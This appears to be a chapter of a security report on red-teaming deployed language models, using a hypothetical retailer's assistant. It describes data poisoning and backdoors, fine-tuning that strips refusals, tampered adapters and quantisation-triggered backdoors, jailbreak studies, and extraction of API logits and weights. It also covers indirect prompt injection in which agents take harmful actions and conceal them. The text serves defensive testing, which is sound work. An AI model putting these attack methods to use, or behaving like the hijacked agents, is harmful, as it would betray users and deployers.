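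Inspectors may also have no distinct component to look for. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with triggers that switch the output language. The parts that processed the triggers overlapped with those that normally choose the language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features in similar models separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

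Access to the training data helps defenders most when the poison is crude. A search for a repeated string followed by random tokens would probably find the gibberish documents. Prose that describes a false technical rule is much harder for a filter to detect. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data. Even a complete search of the corpus for suspicious triggers could miss such an attack.

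### Tests of the data pipeline

A red team can start before the model is finished by adding harmless marker documents to a copy of the raw data and seeing which ones pass the developer's checks. The markers could state facts about an invented town, written as comments, technical notes, sample conversations and gibberish. Using several forms matters because the filters treat them differently. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, as some developers do to improve their data, this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims.

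The team should count the surviving markers after each step and record why the others disappeared, because a filter that rejects a page for poor English has not detected an attack, and a better writer could get past it. The team should also plant enough markers. The comment experiment implies that about 4 per cent of comments survive once they are on a page. At that rate, a team that planted only 20 markers would have about a 45 per cent chance of seeing none get through, and might wrongly conclude that the pipeline was secure. With 100 markers, that chance falls below 2 per cent.

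This test shows whether poison reaches the corpus, but not whether a model learns from it. To test the latter, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several rates, and look for them in the finished model. This would provide evidence at a scale that few outside researchers can afford. The developer would need to record every backdoor and make sure that none could affect users.

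Provenance checks verify where data came from and whether it has changed. For datasets that consist of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each file so that users can detect replacements. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted such checks. Two older datasets already had hashes, but almost none of the third-party download tools checked them. A red team should therefore alter a file in a test copy and confirm that the download software rejects it.

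Hash checks can reject a harmless change, such as a resized image, and they can't show that the original file was clean. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or waiting before including new edits so that moderators have time to reverse them. Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive copies of a web page to find newly added comments, and filtering comments separately from the main text. A red team could test these measures by adding marked edits to private copies of the pages.

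A red team can train small models with known backdoors and use them to test its detectors. Graf and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in roughly nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. The test set should include clean models, models with several kinds of trigger, and models with backdoors designed by someone who knows how the detector works and is trying to defeat it. The people running the detector shouldn't know which models are poisoned. Good results would justify using the detector on larger models, but would not show that it works equally well on them, because backdoors can become stronger or weaker as model size increases.

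The retailer cannot run most of these tests on a model that another company trains, but it can ask the developer which markers it planted, how many got through and what it changed afterwards. The retailer can also limit the damage from an undetected backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring human approval for risky ones.

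## Entry through fine-tuning services and model files

A finished model often changes again before customers use it. The retailer might fine-tune it on support tickets, add a component that someone else trained, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. An attacker can get in at each of these steps, and some of the steps can damage the model's safeguards even without an attack. The developer ran its safety tests before these changes, so the results may no longer apply. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often test only the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

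### Why further training weakens refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a little more training can undo this. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with sets of only 10 to 100 examples. One set contained no harmful requests but gave the model a new identity as an assistant that always obeys. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that ten such examples were enough to make a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. Also in 2023, Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples.

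Researchers have several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe one in which safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, making the model likely to open with a refusal. If the answer opens some other way, the model is about as likely to continue with harmful content as one that never had safety training. Fine-tuning may therefore need to change only those opening words. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two more: safety training may depend on a small part of the weights, and models may drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data. These explanations are compatible, but a deployer cannot use them to predict how much a particular set of examples will weaken safety.

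### Accidental damage by a deployer

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove the safeguards even if the retailer doesn't want it to. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers retrained all of a model's weights on 100 harmless instruction examples. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training reduced the damage, but attacks still succeeded on more than 52 per cent of harmful requests in every version they tested. Some of those versions had complied with none of the requests beforehand.

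Fine-tuning does not always cause this loss. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection that the other experiment also used. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 82 to 95 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and fell only from 100 to 99 per cent in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. LoRA may explain the better result, but the two experiments also used different test requests.

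Specialised models vary in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Medical fine-tuning made the UltraMedical models safer and the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models less safe. The retailer can't predict which group its own assistant will resemble, so it has to measure the assistant's safety. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data lowered safety in several categories. An average could hide a large drop in one of them, so the retailer should also measure each kind of harm separately.

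### Hostile customers of a fine-tuning service

A hostile customer uploads examples to a developer's fine-tuning service and gets back a private copy of the model that answers harmful requests. The developer can inspect the upload before training, most obviously by running a moderation filter over each example.

Egler and colleagues tested how well such checks work. They fine-tuned 13 models, five harmless and eight hostile, through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All the hostile datasets passed moderation because each example looked harmless on its own. Some taught the model a cipher so that the customer could later exchange harmful messages in code. A standard safety benchmark also missed much of the damage, because several models misbehaved only when a request contained the right code or trigger.

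The researchers then gave the job to an auditing agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the uploaded examples, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and adapt the benchmark to what it found. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three examples, used it to ask both models a dangerous question, and decoded a harmful answer from the fine-tuned one. The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

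With all its tools, the agent caught hostile models in 56.2 per cent of audits, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Running the standard benchmark alone caught 19.4 per cent at the same false alarm rate. These figures are fragile because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models, so a rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it would have cut detection to 6.2 per cent.

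Even if the better figures held in practice, most alarms would probably be false. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were hostile, then out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Only about one flagged job in 19 would be hostile. A developer could reasonably use the agent to choose jobs for human review, but not to ban customers automatically. Some of the false alarms would be useful, because the agent also detected harmless datasets that had accidentally weakened a model's safety.

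Other work also suggests that filtering the data is an unreliable defence. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that customers could use moderated fine-tuning services to remove refusals from models, including GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues repeated an attack by Xie and colleagues that uses only ten question-and-answer pairs on everyday topics such as building a birdhouse. Refusals fell from 74 to 6 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 100 to 22 per cent in Qwen3 4B. A reviewer would find no harmful content in those ten pairs. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring the training itself, for example by limiting how closely a model may fit a few examples.

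A fine-tuning service can also help an attacker who has no use for the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues describe how Labunets and colleagues used the error scores that Google's service returned during training to develop prompt injections against Gemini models. Google responded by restricting some training settings, which made the service less flexible for honest customers too. A red team should therefore examine what a service returns to users as well as what it accepts from them.

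OpenAI is closing this entry point by phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped offering the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, so a model that someone tampered with earlier could remain in use. Some honest customers will probably move to open-weight models and have to check model files, which they did not handle before.

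### Holders of open weights

People who download an open-weight model can train it on their own machines, where nobody screens their data. Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each kind of tampering on each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. To exclude models that agreed to everything but had become useless, they counted only results where the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than 10 per cent.

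The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74, including on five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues that compared developers' claims about such defences with independent tests. Developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside red teams found that the best lasted several hundred.

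The gap exists partly because a defence can block a particular way of retraining a model without removing what the model knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reexamined a model whose developers had filtered harmful material out of its training data. It found that just expressing an unfiltered model's weights in a different mathematical form could make that model appear similarly resistant to tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that an attacker may not need to train the model, because simpler methods can bring out harmful knowledge it already has. A red team that tries only fine-tuning may therefore overrate a defence.

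A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should assume that some users will remove its refusals, and test what the model can do without them. The retailer needs to worry about a copy that a stranger has altered only if it downloads one.

### Defences before, during and after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues sort attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. They also test several, mostly on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

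The main danger before fine-tuning is that someone has already altered the model. Gloaguen and colleagues built models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on ordinary data, which activated a hidden behaviour such as inserting advertisements. Testing such a model before fine-tuning would not reveal the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried the attack only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it worked less well when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

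Some older attacks of this kind may work less well on newer models. BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into a few layers of a model, worked almost perfectly on GPT-2. When Li and colleagues tried it on three recent models, its success rate never exceeded 40 per cent and was close to zero in half of their tests.

A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can also defend its model by planting a backdoor that triggers safe behaviour. In BackdoorAlign, the developer adds as few as 11 safety examples to the customer's upload, each beginning with a secret string, and later puts the same string in front of every request. The defence works only while the developer controls the requests, so it can't protect an open-weight model.

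A defence can restrict how fine-tuning changes the weights. Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA, which keeps an adapter's changes away from the parts of the model most involved in safety. After harmless fine-tuning, both models refused 99 per cent of harmful requests. When 5 per cent of the training examples were harmful, refusals fell to 16 per cent in the Llama model and 12 per cent in the Qwen model, compared with 4 and 6 per cent without the defence. SaLoRA could therefore help the retailer avoid accidentally weakening a model's refusals, but it probably wouldn't stop a hostile customer.

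After fine-tuning, defenders can search for hidden behaviour or try to repair the model, but repairs can make it less safe. Antidote, a method that deletes the weights most involved in producing harmful answers, cut a backdoor's success rate from 84 to 44 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct but raised it from 64 to 98 per cent in the base version. The base model's compliance with harmful requests that did not contain the trigger also rose, from 4 to 88 per cent.

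More safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. It reduced the same type of backdoor from 56 to 6 per cent in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but in the Llama one the figure rose slightly, from 82 to 88 per cent.

### Files that run code and files that misbehave

An attacker could tamper with any part of a downloaded model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list most of these parts under packaging and supply chain. They distinguish an attacker who alters files and software from one who supplies fine-tuning data or adapters.

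| Part | What it does | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Add a backdoor or remove refusals; in some file formats, run code when someone opens the file |
| Adapter | Adds a skill or style to an existing model | The same, in a much smaller file that users often share |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens and turns tokens back into text | Change what the model receives or what the user sees |
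| Chat template | Arranges the system prompt and messages into one text for the model | Drop or add instructions in every conversation |
| Loading code | Builds the model in the computer's memory | Steal passwords or install other software |
| Dependencies | Supply the general software that the loading code uses | The same, in every program that uses them |

The most important distinction is between a file that runs malicious code when it loads and one that loads safely but makes the model behave badly. Some formats for storing weights can include code that runs when the computer opens the file. The attacks on Hugging Face in 2024 exploited this. Other formats hold only numbers and descriptions of them, which removes that danger, but the numbers can still make the model behave badly.

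These problems need different tests. To find malicious code, the retailer's security staff should scan the files without opening them, then load the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data. They should watch for unexpected programs, changed files and attempts to contact other computers. They need to do this before anyone sends the model a prompt, because the harm may occur while the model loads. Prompts may also fail to reveal the code, since a model that steals passwords on loading could still answer every question correctly.

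Bad behaviour shows up only when the model runs. A malware scanner is unlikely to flag weights with a backdoor, because the file contains no program. The team therefore has to test the model by prompting it, and should use the same tokenizer and chat template as the retailer will. Templates can affect safety even without an attacker. Li and colleagues report that Lyu and colleagues preserved more of a model's safety by leaving a safety instruction out of the template during fine-tuning and adding it back when the model was in use. If a team tests with one template and deploys with another, the model could appear safer or less safe in testing than it is in use.

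Adapters need particular attention because people combine them freely. In an attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trains a backdoored adapter, merges it with a useful one and shares the result. When Li and colleagues reproduced this on Qwen3 4B, refusals in a test with 99 jailbreak prompts fell from at least 98 per cent to about 10 per cent. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about one percentage point, so a user who checked that the adapter worked would have seen no problem. Safe LoRA, a repair method that had weakened some other backdoors, lowered this one's success rate by at most about 4 points.

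The same experiment on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was much less informative, because that model refused at most 2 per cent of the prompts before the attack. A red team needs to test the unaltered model on the same prompts before it can attribute a failure to an adapter.

Altered copies of models are common and often poorly documented. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small base models. It warns that organisations may have to decide whether to deploy, block or repair such a model without fully knowing how its supplier trained it. The retailer can reduce this problem by starting from the original developer's files and making its own changes.

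### Models that change when compressed

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer possible values, so each one needs fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and can run on a much cheaper computer.

Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit quantisation by producing models that appear sound at full precision but misbehave once a user quantises them. Li and colleagues treat quantisation as a kind of trigger, which the user sets off during routine preparation. A site that tested the published file would not detect the hidden behaviour, and neither would the retailer if it tested the download before converting it.

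Batzolis and colleagues place this risk in their optimisation stage, along with merging, which combines several models by averaging their weights. A backdoor in one of those models can carry over into the merged model. Even without an attacker, each conversion or merge produces new weights that may never have been tested for safety.

### What a signature proves

If the retailer has good reason to believe that a signing key belongs to the developer and has not been stolen, a valid signature shows that a file came from the developer and has not been altered. This protects the retailer if a hub, or an intruder on it, swaps one file for another.

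A signature doesn't show that the model behaves well, and an attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own key. A signature also covers only the files the developer included. If it covers only the weights, an attacker could still replace the chat template.

Many models have no signature, which Batzolis and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of widely adopted standards. They also warn that an attacker could forge a model's bill of materials (its list of components), so the reliability of even a complete list depends on who supplied it.

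The developer's signature also stops being enough once the retailer changes the model, because quantising or merging produces a new file that the original signature cannot verify. The retailer should therefore test its own version, sign it once it passes, and set its servers to reject any other file. The retailer's signature would then also show that this exact file had passed its tests.

### Testing the version that customers use

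The evidence on fine-tuning, adapters, repairs and quantisation supports repeating the safety tests after every conversion, merge or update, on the exact version that will go into service. That version includes the weights at their final precision, any adapters, the tokenizer, the chat template and the software that loads them. For the retailer, this means testing a downloaded model on arrival, after fine-tuning and again after quantising it. The earlier tests are still useful because they show which step caused a failure, but only the last one covers the model that customers will use.

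A short test can detect a large fall in refusals but is a poor way to detect a small one. Li and colleagues used 50 harmful requests in their test with everyday questions, which was enough to show refusals falling from 74 to 6 per cent. But a model that complies with one harmful request in 20 would still refuse all 50 about 8 per cent of the time. The retailer could run a short test after every change and a longer one before each release, with ordinary requests included to check that the assistant hasn't started refusing honest customers.

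Repeated tests can still miss a backdoor's trigger, so the retailer should add test requests based on whatever it has just changed. Egler and colleagues' agent similarly took ideas from the uploaded examples. After fine-tuning on tickets, the retailer could include unusual phrases from those tickets in its requests.

The retailer may not know when a hosted model's files change. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage because they often arrive automatically and without review. The retailer should ask for a fixed version of the model and test any replacement before switching. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring most generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. It may withdraw a preview model with about two weeks' notice, so a retailer whose full test takes a month should not build its assistant on one.

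## Entry through what the deployed model reads

Most attackers can't change a deployed model's weights, but they can write text that it reads. That text comes from users who type into a chat window, programmers who call the model through an API, and third parties whose emails, web pages or records the software fetches. In the retailer's case, these might be a customer asking about an order, a stranger with an account on the developer's API, and a supplier who writes product descriptions.

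One person can belong to more than one group, but sorting inputs by who wrote them still helps a red team because each group has different permissions and goals.

### Users: jailbreaks and direct prompt injection

A jailbreak gets a model to break its safety rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon, while direct prompt injection gets it to follow the user's instructions instead of the deployer's. If a customer talks a shop's assistant into promising a refund after the returns period has ended, that is a direct injection, even though the answer contains nothing dangerous.

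The two attacks break rules set by different organisations. The developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the retailer wrote the refund policy. The retailer can learn something about jailbreaks from the developer's safety results, but very little about whether customers can persuade the model to grant a refund after the returns period. The fixes also differ. Only the developer can retrain a hosted model, but the retailer can enforce its refund policy in ordinary code.

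Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make much the same distinction, but add that a jailbreak can be one goal of an injection. Vassilev and colleagues call any attack by the system's main user a direct prompting attack, including jailbreaks and direct injections. Verma and colleagues use "jailbreak" for getting round either a model's safety training or the application's instructions. If a supplier claims that its model resists jailbreaks, the retailer should ask whether the testers tried to get round the safety training, the application's instructions, or both.

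According to Verma and colleagues, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. The first is that developers train a model towards goals that can conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, and an attacker can exploit the conflict. The second is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, so some requests fall outside it. If the second explanation is right, a model that learns to understand new kinds of input may need new safety training.

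A user may also want to read the text that the software gives the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The same approach can expose database rows or documents that the model was only supposed to summarise. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise deployers to assume that users may recover the system prompt, and to keep secrets out of it. If the retailer's prompt includes a rule that the assistant approves refunds under £20 without checks, a customer who reads it can keep claims below that amount. The red team can put a unique, harmless phrase in a test copy of the prompt and search the assistant's answers for it.

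### Three ways to count a jailbreak

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks on three Anthropic models, the newest of which was Claude Fable 5.1. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks from 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. For each request, Franco ran one method that revised its messages in response to the target's answers and one that tried only once. Of the 15,652 attempts, 1,282 (8.19 per cent) succeeded.

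An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. This rule had a large effect on the results. Across all three targets, the judges reviewed 6,840 answers that the attack software had flagged as possible successes. The most lenient judge rated about two-thirds of them harmful and the strictest a fifth, while 47 per cent met the four-of-five rule. If Franco had required all five judges to agree, the figure could not have exceeded 20 per cent.

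The 8.19 per cent is a success rate per attempt, not per message, and one attempt with the adaptive method is a search that may involve many messages. It also combines topics with very different success rates. The method that tried only once succeeded in 45.6 per cent of its attempts on requests about psychological manipulation.

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Fable 5, failed in only 2.72 per cent of attempts on the same requests. But Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so some or all of the difference could come from a better attacker, and the result doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 is weaker.

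*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that succeed more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with Franco's results, in which Fable 5 produced 426 harmful answers, because a model can give harmful answers even if no single jailbreak works reliably. An attacker needs only one success to get a single forbidden answer, but needs a method that keeps working to use the model for a long criminal project.

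*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters that guard a model, describes a third scoring rule. The researchers paid people to attack through an API, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. An answer counted only if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards, so a model that appears to comply but gives vague or useless information has not failed.

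The retailer cannot tell from any of these results how its own assistant would behave, because the tests did not include its system prompt, its refund function or any filter it has added. The retailer needs testers who use the actual chat window from ordinary customer accounts.

### API callers: what extra settings reveal

Unlike the retailer's customers, a programmer with an API account may be able to change the model's settings and see token probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues treat both abilities as part of an attacker's query access. Each setting is a separate entry point because an attacker can use it without writing any hostile text.

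Two research teams showed in 2024 how much callers could learn through these settings. Both used logit bias, which lets a caller measure the gap between a token's score and the top score by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the gap could be anything from 0 to 100, 20 queries narrow that range to a width of about 0.0001. At 20 queries per token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 2 million queries to get every score for one prompt.

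The design of the model's last layer makes a shortcut possible. Before choosing a token, the model represents the text so far as a list h of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, and the token scores are W × h. If v is 100,000 and d is 4,096, then 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 scores, and every possible list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 lists, the columns of W.

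*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) turns this into a faster method. The attacker collects complete lists for about 4,096 different prompts. For any later prompt, the attacker measures only 4,096 scores, works out which mixture of the collected lists would produce them, and calculates the rest. At 20 queries per score, each later prompt takes about 82,000 queries instead of 2 million.

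The attacker must pay for the initial collection. The table compares an API that returns only the chosen token with one that also returns the top five probabilities. The second API lets the caller measure four scores per call.

| What the API returns | One complete list, without the shortcut | Initial collection of 4,096 lists | Each later list, with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen token only (20 calls per score) | 2 million calls | 8.2 billion calls | 82,000 calls |
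| The top five probabilities (4 scores per call) | 25,000 calls | 102 million calls | About 1,000 calls |

The estimates by Finlayson and colleagues imply a price of about $5 per million calls, so the initial collection would cost about $512 with probabilities and about $41,000 without them. Someone who wanted only a few lists would do better to skip the shortcut. But a high cost per attacker is weak protection, because one person can make the collection and publish it, and everyone else can then pay the lower price until the developer changes the last layer.

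Twenty queries per score is also a cautious assumption. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) needed an average of 3.7 without seeing any probabilities, because their best method tested several tokens at once. When they could see the top five probabilities, they needed one query for every four scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the same property to recover part of a model. They collected a list of scores for each of many random prompts and checked whether each new list was a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Usually none of the first d lists is, but every later list is, so the number of lists collected before this happens gives d. They tested the method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a known hidden dimension of 2,048, and their estimate was correct to within about one. Further algebra on the same lists recovers W multiplied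 by an unknown d × d matrix.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. Recovering the last layer cost $4 for one small model, ada, and $12 for another, babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the hidden dimension for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were correct and asked them not to publish the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published an estimate of 4,096 for the hidden dimension of one version. They had measured between 4,600 and 4,650, but chose 4,096 because they thought that errors in the data had inflated the number and that developers usually choose powers of two.

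The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, it has about 131 million, or 2 per cent of the total. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. A competitor could not build a rival product from it. The finding still matters because developers had assumed an API kept all of a model's weights private.

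### What providers changed, and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues told them about the attack. Verma and colleagues quote Finlayson and colleagues as saying that OpenAI began to return the top probabilities from before any logit bias was applied. A caller could no longer push a rare token into the top five and read off its probability, but the slow search still worked. Verma and colleagues add that OpenAI's latest models at the time did not offer logit bias, which blocked the slow search too.

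Removing logit bias would take away a setting that programmers use to block unwanted words or keep answers in a fixed format. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. They also suggest that an API could allow logit bias or probabilities in a request, but not both, because having both made their attack about ten times cheaper.

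Removing the setting also takes away one way for customers to check on the developer. According to Finlayson and colleagues, if the scores change but remain mixtures of the same basic lists, the developer has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the basic lists change too, the update reached the last layer. A deployer such as the retailer could use this to detect unannounced updates. Finlayson and colleagues therefore regard the leak as a useful feature, while Carlini, Paleka and colleagues treat it as a flaw to fix. A developer could satisfy both groups by announcing every update and removing the setting.

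More recent work suggests that even a short list of scores reveals more than a caller asked for. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used a model's top 20 scores to predict features of the input that the query was not about. They did better than chance after training on as few as 100 examples, but were less accurate than classifiers with access to the model's internals. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering many commercial models' hidden reasoning, including users' private access keys, from real sessions that people had published online. A red team should therefore examine everything an API returns, including parts that customers are not meant to be able to read.

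Settings can affect safety as well as secrecy. Verma and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues, who got models to break their safety rules by exploiting the settings that control how a model selects tokens. A developer that tests only the default settings could miss this. Hayes and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Providers often process several customers' requests together, and a hostile request in such a batch could change the model's answer to another customer who had no contact with the attacker and read nothing the attacker wrote.

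The retailer's customers can't use these settings unless the retailer's software passes them on. The red team should test whether it does by adding extra parameters to the requests that the chat window sends to the retailer's server. If the server forwards them to the developer, any customer can use these settings as an API caller would.

### Third parties: one stream and borrowed authority

Greshake and colleagues published an early systematic study of indirect prompt injection in 2023. They argued, as Verma and colleagues recount, that adding retrieval to a model blurs the line between data and instructions. They also demonstrated attacks on real systems, including Bing's chatbot and a code generator. Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrated effects, including blocking a chatbot's search function and making it hide certain sources or give false summaries. The person harmed is often the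 user, who may never see the text that caused the harm.

Ordinary software can separate data from instructions. A programmer can send a database a command with blanks in it, and the database will treat whatever fills the blanks as data, even if it looks like another command. A language model has no such mechanism, because it receives everything as one stream of text. The retailer's software can put markers around an email and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the model has to interpret the markers and the warning as text too. They may make an attack less likely to work, but they don't prevent it.

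The problem is worse when the assistant has permissions the attacker lacks. The customer who wrote the refund email cannot issue refunds, but the assistant can. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to serve someone who lacks it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

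Help pages and emails are the most obvious routes into the retailer's assistant, but third-party text can also arrive in tool results and stored memory. A tool result may look like the retailer's own data but contain an outsider's words, such as a product review or the delivery note on a parcel. A stored memory can outlast its source, so if the assistant saves a false statement from an email as a fact about a customer, deleting the email won't remove the statement from memory.

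Verma and colleagues describe a defence against planted documents that contain false information but no instructions, as in PoisonedRAG. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately and the software then combines the answers, so a few bad passages can affect only a few of the answers. This would help when many pages discuss a question, but it would do little to protect answers about the retailer's returns policy if only one help page covers it, because no other passage could contradict a false one.

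After the 2023 case in which Bing's chatbot gave a user a fraudulent gift card link, Microsoft warned website owners that it could rank their sites lower or remove them from its results for planting hidden instructions. This gives owners of established sites a reason not to plant such instructions, but it's a weaker deterrent for someone who can abandon one site and open another. A deployer has no comparable power over strangers who send it emails.

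### Competitions with real attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents based on 13 models, in 41 scenarios where the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant whether any emails are urgent. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and wants the assistant to leave a different email, about an important deadline, out of its summary and mark it as read.

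Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. None of the 13 models was immune, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are less useful for choosing a model today.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed what had happened. A program checked the action, and a judge model checked the reply. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users usually read the reply and not the long record of an agent's actions. This demanding standard leaves out some attacks that would matter to a deployer. For example, if the assistant pays a false refund and then mentions it to the customer, the retailer has still lost the money.

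The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Of these, 12.8 per cent succeeded, which measures how often participants were right to think an attack had worked. The lower rate counts every attempt, whether or not it was submitted.

Under the rules, attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than an outsider would normally know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong because, although the extra information made the task easier, the average includes attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker might do much better.

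An earlier, larger competition had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded more often than direct ones. The researchers also ran a subset of the attacks and counted how many kinds of forbidden behaviour they could produce. One query per behaviour was enough to produce 20 to 60 per cent of them, depending on the model, and ten queries produced nearly all of them for most models. A persistent attacker can therefore have a high chance of success even when few individual attempts succeed.

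### Setting up the tests

The table shows how the retailer and the developer could divide these tests by writer.

| Writer | Who plays the attacker | What the tester may write to | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone with an ordinary customer account | The chat window | A forbidden answer, a leaked system prompt or an action the customer has no right to request |
| API caller | A programmer with a paid account and a fixed budget | Messages and every setting the API offers | Information the developer meant to withhold, or a forbidden answer |
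| Third party | Someone with no account and no view of the conversation | An email, a web page, a field in a tool result or text that the assistant may save to memory | An unauthorised action, data sent to an outsider or a false answer to an honest user |

A tester who plays a third party must not type anything into the chat. A colleague should play the honest user and ask an ordinary question, such as where a parcel is. If the colleague instead asks the assistant to follow the instructions in an email, the test shows only that the assistant obeys its user.

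The retailer also has to decide how much its testers should know. An outsider wouldn't normally know the name of the refund function, but a former employee might. The team could run the same test with and without the name. If the attack succeeds only when the testers have the name, the retailer is relying partly on secrecy, which will fail if the system prompt leaks.

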